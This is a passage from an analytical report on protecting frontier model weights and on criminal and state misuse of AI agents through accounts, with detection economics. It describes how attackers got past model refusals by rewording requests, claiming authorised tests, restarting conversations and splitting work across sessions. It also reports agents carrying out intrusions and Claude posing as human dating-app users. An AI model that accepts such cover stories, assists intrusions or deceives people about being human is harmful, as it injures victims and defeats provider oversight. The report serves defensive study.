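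The same calculation shows that RAND's own examples are inconsistent. As well as the 1 percent limit, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of about 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the 4-bit copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in 20 months, or a quarter of it in five. Sticking to 1 percent of 2 TB would leave each of the 50 researchers with about 33 MB a month, which would restrict their work far more than a 1 GB allowance.

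Output is even harder to cap on servers that answer customers. NVIDIA's figures for its GB300 rack imply that 72 GPUs can serve about 4,100 agents at 30 tokens a second each. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the rack sends out about 4 Mbit/s of legitimate answers, almost 80 times the 50 kbit/s cap. A thief who used a tenth of that output could send out the 4-bit copy in less than eight months.

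RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, each camp may be right about different machines. A strict cap looks excellent for a research server that mostly returns test scores. The cap on a busy production rack has to be loose enough to let customers' answers through, so the laboratory also has to check that the outgoing data is really text from the model. RAND's warning signs include a large volume of output that no human could read.

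An attacker who has taken over a server can switch off a limit enforced in its software, so SL4 puts the limit in separate hardware. The hardware limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a drive, which takes the same few minutes whether the network runs at 1 Gbit/s or is disconnected. Against physical theft, the laboratory has to rely on guards, searches, disabled USB ports, and on disk encryption, which helps only if the thief doesn't also get the key.

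### Where the laboratories stand

The Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, and accounts of the results differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places both companies "at or just below" security level three (SL3), while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* places both below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

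It matters whether a laboratory is at SL3 or just below it, because protection against insiders begins at SL3. A laboratory that has most of the SL3 controls but lets too many people copy the weights might keep out a criminal gang and still lose the model to one of its own engineers.

Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and this is a serious limitation. An outsider can't easily find out how many employees can copy the weights, whether two people really review each sensitive change, or what the hardware does to outbound traffic. The true security level could be higher or lower than the reviews suggest.

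However, Anthropic's account supports the main conclusion. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers who string together new zero-days were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to get there. The dispute is therefore mostly about how close Anthropic is to SL3, and nobody in it claims that the company could reliably stop a capable state.

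Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is hard to reconcile with a complete SL3, because RAND's third class of attackers includes a senior member of the research team who turns against the company. Anthropic may be using "sophisticated" more narrowly, for example to mean employees trained by a foreign agency. Ordinary disgruntled staff would then still be in scope.

OpenAI has been less specific about which attacks it can stop. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which the company said it kept the weights of its proprietary models within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. This identifies who held copies at the time but doesn't give a level of protection. Sharing the weights with Microsoft also makes their security depend on Microsoft's. RAND's examples include an attack in which hackers obtained a Microsoft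 cryptographic key and used it to get into accounts at dozens of organisations.

RAND defines SL4 by the standard operations of leading state groups, and estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 of these a year. A laboratory below SL4 is therefore exposed to routine operations, and even one at SL3 depends partly on these groups not choosing its weights as a target. That seems a weak protection, given how much a frontier model is worth.

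The known losses are not enough to determine how often theft succeeds. The Meta and Mistral leaks became known because copies were circulating, so they provide little evidence about quiet theft by a state.

### One company's agent against another's network

The reviews measure laboratories against RAND's 2024 descriptions of attackers, written before AI agents could do much of the work of a break-in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude.

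At SL3, an intruder on a laboratory's network may still be far from stealing its model, because the weights are protected by further barriers, including dedicated machines, restricted interfaces and a second layer of security. The Hacktron case is therefore better evidence about the outer defences than about the protection of the weights. But a foothold inside the company lets an attacker look for passwords, forgotten copies of the weights and people with better access.

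The security a laboratory needs depends as much on the size of the attacking team as on the target. By size alone, a team of three falls between RAND's second class of attacker, a lone professional, and its third, a team of ten. If an agent lets three people do the work of ten, defending against a group that once required SL2 now requires SL3. A laboratory's protection can therefore become inadequate even if its staff make no mistakes.

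The case also makes the two routes harder to separate. Anthropic had a chance to see and block the researchers' requests to Claude, while OpenAI couldn't see them. In that sense, each company's account safeguards help protect the other's weights. A laboratory that put all its effort into guarding its own weights and let its agents help anyone break into networks would make theft easier across the industry, and attackers might even use its own model against it.

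Each laboratory has a reason to spend too little on safeguards, because it pays for them and annoys its own customers with them, while competitors get some of the benefit. An agreement between laboratories to warn each other of attacks would help, since the company whose agent is being used may notice an attack before the victim does.

Blocking the work outright would be a poor solution, because a classifier strict enough to stop every attempted break-in would also stop security firms, which look for weaknesses so that companies can fix them. An attacker whom one provider blocks can also switch to an open-weight model, though probably a weaker one. Account safeguards can reduce the number of capable attackers who reach a laboratory's network, but the laboratory still needs to assume that some will have a very good agent.

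### Ideas can leak without a file

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value if its algorithmic insights leaked. These are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, such as a new training method or a better way to select data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable insights are very short. An employee could reveal an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which almost all modern language models use, in an overheard phone call. A cap of 400 KB an hour on outgoing data would not stop someone from sending a few lines of pseudocode.

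The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, including six that the researchers added for this purpose. They include questioning employees in casual conversation, approaching former staff and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The 20 experts who took part were most worried about people. A researcher may say too much at a conference without breaking into anything, taking money or realising what happened.

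A thief can use stolen weights at once, but still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use a stolen training method. A criminal gang would have little use for the method unless it could find a buyer. A state or rival company that already trains large models might prefer the method to the weights, because it can improve every model they build afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

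The main defence for research insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. This conflicts with how AI research is done, since progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. A laboratory can protect its weights and insights to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one that aims for level four for its weights and only level two for its insights, because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. That choice makes sense against a thief who wants a working model today, but less sense against a competitor with its own data centres, which could hire away a few researchers instead of stealing the weights.

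## How agents are misused through accounts

An attacker who uses a model through accounts doesn't have to get past the protections around the weights but does need accounts that keep working. The simplest way to get an account is to sign up and pay. Attackers also sign up under false identities, steal API keys and login sessions from customers, or buy access from resellers who pool many accounts. The method affects who pays for the computing and how much a ban disrupts the attacker.

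| Way in | Who pays for the computing | What the attacker loses in a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | The attacker | The account |
| False identity | The attacker, or the provider if the account is a free trial | One account, perhaps out of many |
| Stolen key or session | The customer who owns it | The time it takes to find another |
| Reseller | Often the owner of a stolen key, while the attacker pays the reseller a small fee | Very little, if the reseller supplies a replacement |

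### Where the accounts come from

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two China-linked groups that sought accounts in bulk. UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available script that automatically registers and then cancels paid AI accounts. UNC5673 used software that pools Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts so several people can share them. If a group loses one pooled account, it can keep using the others. Developers also use pooling software for ordinary reasons, such as managing several companies' models from one place, so a provider can't treat it as proof of misuse.

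Resellers get most of their stolen access from customers who accidentally exposed their own keys, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on eight months of misuse. A developer might post code online without removing the key, or leave the key in a mobile app that anyone can download. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys.

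Other groups look for AI systems that companies have left open to the internet. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a campaign in which decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Three groups worked together to find exposed systems, check that the access worked and sell it.

Some resellers cheat their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

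Low prices suggest that stolen access is plentiful. Long Yue's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose team found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97 percent discount would cut to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) mentions Jet Night, a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

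In two of its cases, Anthropic traced the stolen keys to customers' systems and found that the attackers had not compromised its own systems. A laboratory can cancel a key it finds posted online, but it can't make every customer store keys properly.

### What a stolen key is worth

A criminal with a stolen AI key can sell it, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their identity because the activity appears under the owner's name, all at the same time. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers took a victim's AI key along with its other data and used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

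Security researchers call the theft of paid AI access LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims face hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. In the most extreme cases David cites from the same research, some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and others a total of $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

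A bill of $100,000 a day is about $4,200 an hour, within the range of $1,000 to $6,000 an hour estimated earlier for running a thousand agents on a stolen copy of a model. The money probably buys fewer agents at a provider's list prices, but the attacker pays none of it and needs no hardware or engineers. The $1 million total equals the whole budget RAND allows a major criminal group for one operation. A lone attacker with a good supply of stolen keys can therefore use far more computing than one would expect from RAND's budget classes.

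Misuse through a stolen key is harder for a provider to deal with than misuse through a fraudster's own account, because closing the account may shut down a genuine customer's business. Identity checks at sign-up don't help, since the key is stolen after the real customer has passed them. The customer pays for the thief's usage unless the provider writes off the bill, and a provider that doesn't write it off has less financial reason to look for stolen keys.

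Attackers also steal computing power. Hultquist said that criminals and state-backed groups had broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victims' expense. SecurityBrief describes another of Google's cases, in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware.

Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could also run it on hijacked servers, so the cost of renting hardware may be a weaker barrier than the earlier figures imply. Sixteen high-end GPUs would be hard to hide in most companies' accounts for a month, although Hultquist warned that a company that has just installed AI systems might assume the extra usage was its own.

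### GTG-1002 and the agent's share of the work

Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored operation built around Claude Code, in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

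The group's operators chose the targets, and the agent scouted several of them at once. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The agent also spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, which a person reviewed in five to twenty minutes.

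Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, far too many for a person to direct each one. The estimate measures effort, though, and people chose every target. Even so, this was a large change from a criminal case Anthropic identified in June 2025, in which people directed the intrusions throughout.

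The agent reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. These errors may partly explain why so few of the 30 attempts succeeded. They are weak evidence about later operations, because models have improved a great deal since September 2025.

After the intrusions, the group apparently passed its access to other teams for longer-term work, as a large organisation would, so at the time it was reasonable to think only a state could run the whole campaign.

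### The operations of 2026

The Russian-speaking operation GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to state espionage, mostly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and defence companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count covers organisations targeted, including some that appeared only in the group's plans or scouting.

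GTG-20006 used agents at almost every stage of its operations. The agents researched targets, set up phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rewrote it and tested it again. People chose individual targets and adjusted the agents' instructions when a process needed refining.

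The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Defenders have traditionally slowed groups like this by learning to recognise their tools, which forced them to spend time building new ones. If agents can rebuild the tools in hours, each new detection rule delays them for less time.

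GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates. It targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields including education, retail, energy, health care and government. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and some of the research continued while the team was away. Another 13 agents collected public material on a schedule, much of it about foreign militaries. The team developed the system, used its output and joined in once the agents had found a way into a network. The agents scouted foreign governments, but the team concentrated its own hands-on work on victims in China.

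The team took students' personal data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its search for new software flaws may matter more in the long run. One automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The team also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intrusions.

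The prices RAND gives for zero-days start at $10,000, so a dozen would cost at least $120,000, and RAND regarded collecting them in bulk as something states do. Yet a team that included two students was using accounts to build up a stock of flaws that could also help someone steal a model's weights, though some of the flaws may not work outside the team's laboratory.

The ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, stole companies' data and threatened to publish it unless the companies paid. Often an affiliate, possibly with no understanding of the victim's systems, gave the agent a broad goal, such as collecting data with a particular stolen password, and let it work out how those systems fitted together.

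One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an affiliate used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Other victims included an airline, where the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data.

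These attacks took hours, whereas the affiliates used one stolen AI key for three weeks. Cancelling the key after a week would have protected later victims, but not a company that had already lost its database. A provider deciding how many investigators to hire should therefore consider how quickly they can act as well as how many accounts they eventually close.

GTG-50029 was one French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The campaign lasted a month and relied entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist directed agents that scouted websites, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The hacktivist also used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites.

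The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some showing people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this with data from older breaches and built an anonymous search site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. A few years ago, building that site would have been a substantial software project.

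### Cases from Google and OpenAI

In another intrusion described by Google and reported in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers compromised a cloud system and then used agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign that collected login details in bulk. The whole operation took less than six hours.

In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group also described a suspected China-linked attacker that used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One kept a running record of the target's systems, which the agent used to choose its next tool. The other looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Google didn't say which model was behind either framework. It could have been an open-weight model, in which case a provider would have had no account to ban.

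The same report describes criminals who planned to use a zero-day in a mass attack. Google is highly confident that they found and exploited the flaw with an AI model's help, but doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the warning may have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its models. The users of one cluster posed as Americans on social media and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The users of the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

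The people running these accounts chose the topics. ChatGPT wrote short comments, made or edited images and, for the first cluster, supplied code for managing many social media accounts. It refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI placed the campaigns in the lowest category of a scale of how far such material spreads, because most of the posts it found drew little or no response.

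Scams and influence campaigns also dominate OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. A model can write a thousand comments for such a campaign, but the operators still have to get real people to read and believe them. An agent that copies a company's database does damage without needing an audience. This is a good reason to give intrusion more weight than propaganda when deciding which account misuse to tackle first, although a campaign close to an election could be an exception.

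### What spread in a year

In September 2025, people in GTG-1002 chose the targets and agents did most of the rest. By the following summer, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. GTG-1002 had built its own scaffolding, but GTG-50029 and the Russian-speaking criminal operation GTG-50020 could use a publicly available framework that did much of the same job.

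Criminals have also started to sell the tools and the access together. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums that runs on stolen AI keys. A buyer may not need to build scaffolding or have an account. Google has reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic about who benefits, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

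The hacktivist's campaign shows that one person with stolen keys can now get into more than a dozen organisations, which is enough to do serious harm. On the published numbers, the hacktivist got into at least a third of the targets, a higher rate than the state-sponsored group GTG-1002, which got into a handful out of about 30. The comparison is unfair to GTG-1002, because a large technology company is much harder to break into than a political party's website, and because the models improved between the two campaigns.

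The attacks were mostly familiar. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and equipment that nobody had updated, so the usual defences still help. But the attacks now take less of an attacker's time. A small think tank was once safe partly because no skilled attacker would spend a week on it, and an agent can now do much of that week's work while its operator does something else.

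More autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. In several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step. A skilled attacker directing an agent may be more dangerous than an unskilled one running a fully automatic system, but safeguards that detect only unattended agents would miss such attacks.

### How much the cases can show

Anthropic calls its September cases the most notable and novel it has found and says they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of what attackers can do with an agent, but not of how often they do it. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and most of the details come from records that outsiders can't examine. Estimating the total harm from account misuse would also require figures on ordinary cases, including the many attempts that presumably fail or achieve little.

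All of the malicious cyber activity in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found none on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The only misuse it reported on models of that class was one case of distillation. The safeguards may well explain much of this difference, but the weaker models were evidently good enough for these attackers, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse of the stronger ones.

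Lack of interest is a less likely explanation. GTG-50020, which had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies, stole keys from a company that supplies AI services. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it failed after trying more than a dozen approaches.

If account safeguards keep attackers from using the strongest models for hacking, those models' weights become more valuable to steal, because attackers could then use the models for hacking only by obtaining a copy. A laboratory that tightens account safeguards on a new model should therefore expect more interest in its weights, at least from states and other attackers who could realistically steal them.

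## Detecting misuse among ordinary use

A provider has records of every attack run through its accounts, but they are mixed in with the records of everyone else's use. Most people who ask an agent to scan a network or test a password have a legitimate reason, and some do it for a living. Providers look for misuse with several layers of checks, each of which uses more information than the one before and usually takes longer.

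### Five layers of detection

The first layer of detection is classifiers that check single requests, which are quick enough to stop a response before it reaches the user. Both these classifiers and the model's own refusals work best against openly harmful requests. They are weaker against harmful requests that look ordinary, since the code for a fake login page, for example, is much the same as the code for a real one. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into what looked like ordinary web development.

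The second layer reads signals from inside the model. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in the intermediate values a model's network produces while working on a request. It might detect that the model is processing a request as password theft even though the wording is bland. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to produce those values anyway. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has extended its probes to behaviour that its riskiest banned accounts had in common, but they give no error rates. A probe depends on how the model interprets the text, so a good cover story may get past it. Only the company running the model can use a probe, which rules out most businesses that build products on somebody else's model.

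The third layer is reviewing a whole session, usually with another model. An agent might scan a network, try a password, log in to the next machine, and repeat the process. That sequence looks much more suspicious than any one of its steps. Anthropic is developing signals for such sequences, including long runs of unattended steps and points where the agent decides where to go next. Attackers can respond by splitting the work across more sessions. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It gave separate copies of the agent different jobs, such as coding and reviewing, and divided the work so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all.

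The fourth layer is checking for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, network address or set of instructions. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, always in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. A pattern that regular should be easy to match across accounts. A shared VPN exit point is weaker evidence. Anthropic found the same commercial one in two related Chinese surveillance cases, but thousands of unrelated people may also use it. Misuse of stolen keys is even harder to detect, because the attacker's requests are mixed in with a genuine customer's. The number of accounts is also a problem. Anthropic has described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

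Human investigators, the last layer, can use information from outside the service. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to another in Kenya. Investigators can also check whether a supposed security firm exists or whether a "test" target has agreed to be tested, which no classifier can work out from a transcript. There are very few investigators, so the earlier layers have to select which cases reach them.

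### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are malicious. Even a detector that catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the innocent ones would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be correct.

A second detector then examines only the flagged sessions. It keeps 90 percent of the malicious ones and 1 percent of the innocent ones.

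| Stage | Malicious sessions | Innocent sessions | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second detector | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

The second stage makes human review possible. If an investigator needs ten minutes for a first look at an alert and can spend six hours a day on reviews, the 10,095 alerts from the first detector would occupy 280 investigators every day of the week. The 186 alerts left after the second detector would occupy 31, even at an hour each. Because the second detector processes only about a thousandth of the traffic, it can also be slower and more expensive to run than the first.

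Automatic bans are still a bad idea at that point. More than half would affect innocent customers, about 36,500 a year. Blocking a single request or asking the customer for more information does much less damage when the detector is wrong, so it makes sense to automate those steps and leave most bans to a person.

Repeated alerts on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single alert, but sessions on the same account are not independent. A penetration tester who sets off both detectors on Monday will probably set them off again on Tuesday, doing the same job. Squaring the one in 100,000 chance that an innocent session sets off both detectors therefore underestimates the chance of two false alerts from the same customer.

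The same problem affects the second detector. Its 1 percent false-alarm rate has to hold for innocent sessions that the first detector wrongly flagged, which are the hardest in the service to tell apart from misuse. If the two detectors make similar mistakes and the second flags 10 percent of these sessions, investigators face 1,000 false alarms a day. A second detector therefore helps most when it uses different information, such as the customer's history, rather than the same text.

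The result also depends heavily on how common misuse is, which nobody outside the companies knows and the companies may not know either. With 1,000 malicious sessions a day, the same two detectors would produce 855 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and automatic bans would look much more reasonable. With ten, only about nine alerts would be correct, and there would still be 100 false ones. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the amount of ordinary traffic, so a growing service needs more reviewers or better detectors even if the number of attackers stays the same.

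A provider can improve its odds of finding misuse by searching a smaller group in which it is more common, but most people in that group may still be doing nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What the 832 banned accounts reveal

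Guru and colleagues studied the largest published set of detected cases, 832 accounts banned over one year after automated safeguards and investigators found them. They mapped the accounts' activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations of particular techniques.

The study's risk score adds points for three components, up to a maximum of 100. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so an account with no known victim would score zero even if its owner had built working malware. With addition, that account still scores above zero. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

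The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network, was the best single marker of a high risk score. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The signals investigators traditionally look at were much less useful. The number of different techniques, like technical skill, predicted the score only weakly (r = 0.27, or about 7 percent of the variation). About 80 percent of the accounts had used Claude Code, but scores did not differ significantly between people who used only the chat window, only the API or only coding agents.

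A detector should therefore give more weight to what the agent is doing than to who seems to be using it or how. But lateral movement alone would be far too narrow a test, because only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model for it, while 560 used it to develop malware. A provider that waited for signs of lateral movement would also miss its best chance to act before anyone broke in.

The link between lateral movement and risk is also partly built into the score. Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the most heavily weighted activities, so accounts that use it will tend to score higher whatever else they do. An independent measure, such as the victims' losses, would test the link more convincingly.

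Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33 to 56 percent. If Anthropic became better at finding people who were already inside a victim's network, the riskier share of its bans would grow even if attackers behaved as before. Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what the accounts did. Searching a victim's system for user accounts became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent more common, while tool development fell by 12 percent. These changes fit a real shift towards live attacks, but better detection of live attacks could produce the same figures.

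Nor can a study of attackers whom Anthropic caught show how many it missed.

### What outsiders found on attackers' servers

Attackers occasionally leave records where others can find them. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a case from June 2026. The owner of a hacked server discovered that the intruder was running attacks from it, saved the intruder's files and passed them to OALABS, a security research group. The files held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

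Claude recorded nine policy violations in all those sessions, and Codex recorded one. The attacker described everything as an authorised security test and reworded requests that were blocked. The instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and the agent worked out the rest. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* adds that most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which is hard to pass off as testing. The logs don't show that the attacker made any money.

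Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions is about 1 percent at most, far below the 95 percent in the worked example. The comparison is a little unfair because the logs contain only the blocks that the agents displayed, and a provider may also flag a session silently and review it later. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS described as at least a generation behind the best models of the time.

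Still, ten blocks could have been enough to find this attacker if someone had connected them and looked at the rest of the sessions. But honest users trigger blocks too. OALABS triggered several while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs, so judged by blocks alone, its researchers looked somewhat like the attacker.

The attacker hadn't opened the account either. A software developer had used that installation of Claude for website design until someone compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything to another machine two weeks later. A switch from web design to breaking into companies is a fairly strong warning sign, but only a system that compares new sessions with old ones could detect it. Help Net Security's report mentions no action by Anthropic or OpenAI. Banning one account might not have achieved much, since the attacker had several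 other stolen Claude installations in storage.

In the second find, the Israeli firm Gambit Security discovered a server that Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, had accidentally exposed. The firm recovered 28 sessions with the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), the sessions ran from 8 April to 21 May 2026, and the agent refused requests only a handful of times. The hacker almost always got round a refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that the attack was a test. In one log, the agent reasoned, "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

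Opening a new session after a refusal works against any safeguard that checks one session at a time. It should work much less well against one that tracks the account, because an ordinary customer has little reason to respond to a refusal by starting over and insisting that the same job is legal. This pattern may have been harder to notice because the hacker used Anthropic's model through Cursor. Cursor had the customer relationship, and Anthropic might not have been able to tell which of Cursor's many users was behind a request.

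Reuters identified six of the victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* gives Gambit's count as ten and dates the last session to 26 May. CloudSEK, a security firm in Singapore that also examined the server, found more than twenty targeted organisations between April and July, but it didn't separate the attacks that used AI from the rest. Most of the agent's commands failed the first time, but Gambit's director of threat intelligence thought it made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster.

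Cursor, its owner SpaceX and Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters, so there is no public evidence that any of them noticed the group before Gambit did. It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI noticed a breach of nine Mexican government organisations before Gambit reconstructed it from 1,088 recovered prompts. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* found no public post from either company about it. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco studied logs that hackers had exposed from four coding tools and found that the hackers got past the safeguards easily.

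These logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them where outsiders could find them, so they are no more representative than Anthropic's bans, and careful attackers may be missing from both. But combining the two would be more informative than another count of bans. If outsiders recovered the logs of 20 attackers and the provider had already banned 12 of them, its catch rate would be about 60 percent, assuming that attackers who are careless with their servers aren't also easier for the provider to catch. Only the providers can do this check, because only they can match the logs to accounts.

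### How long misuse lasts before a ban

Published cases rarely include both the date of the first misuse and the date of the ban. They more often include the length of the campaign, or of the part that investigators could reconstruct.

| Case | Known length of misuse | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecoms and government databases | Nine months | Anthropic |
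| Breach of Mexican government organisations | About seven weeks | Gambit |
| Aur0ra's use of Cursor | Six to seven weeks | Gambit |
| Hacktivist's use of stolen keys | One month | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters affiliate's use of one stolen key | About three weeks | Anthropic |

The Star's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025) covers the nine-month case. That case is the oldest of the five, and detection may have improved since. The attacker may also have been unusually patient. The ten days Anthropic spent mapping GTG-1002 don't belong in the table, because they start at detection and leave out the time the group was active before then.

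The hacktivist carried out at least 14 break-ins, about one every two days. If the break-ins were evenly spread, a ban after one week would have spared ten or eleven victims, but even a ban after two days would probably have come too late for the first. Protecting the first victim requires a safeguard that acts while the agent is working, which brings back the false alarms of automatic blocking.

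A ban may not end the misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it could link to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

### Harm that no single exchange reveals

Even a perfect classifier of requests would miss some misuse, because the requests themselves are harmless. A China-based app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 fake users and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 customers, who paid to keep talking. Real people also appeared on the apps to take video calls and make the apps look genuine.

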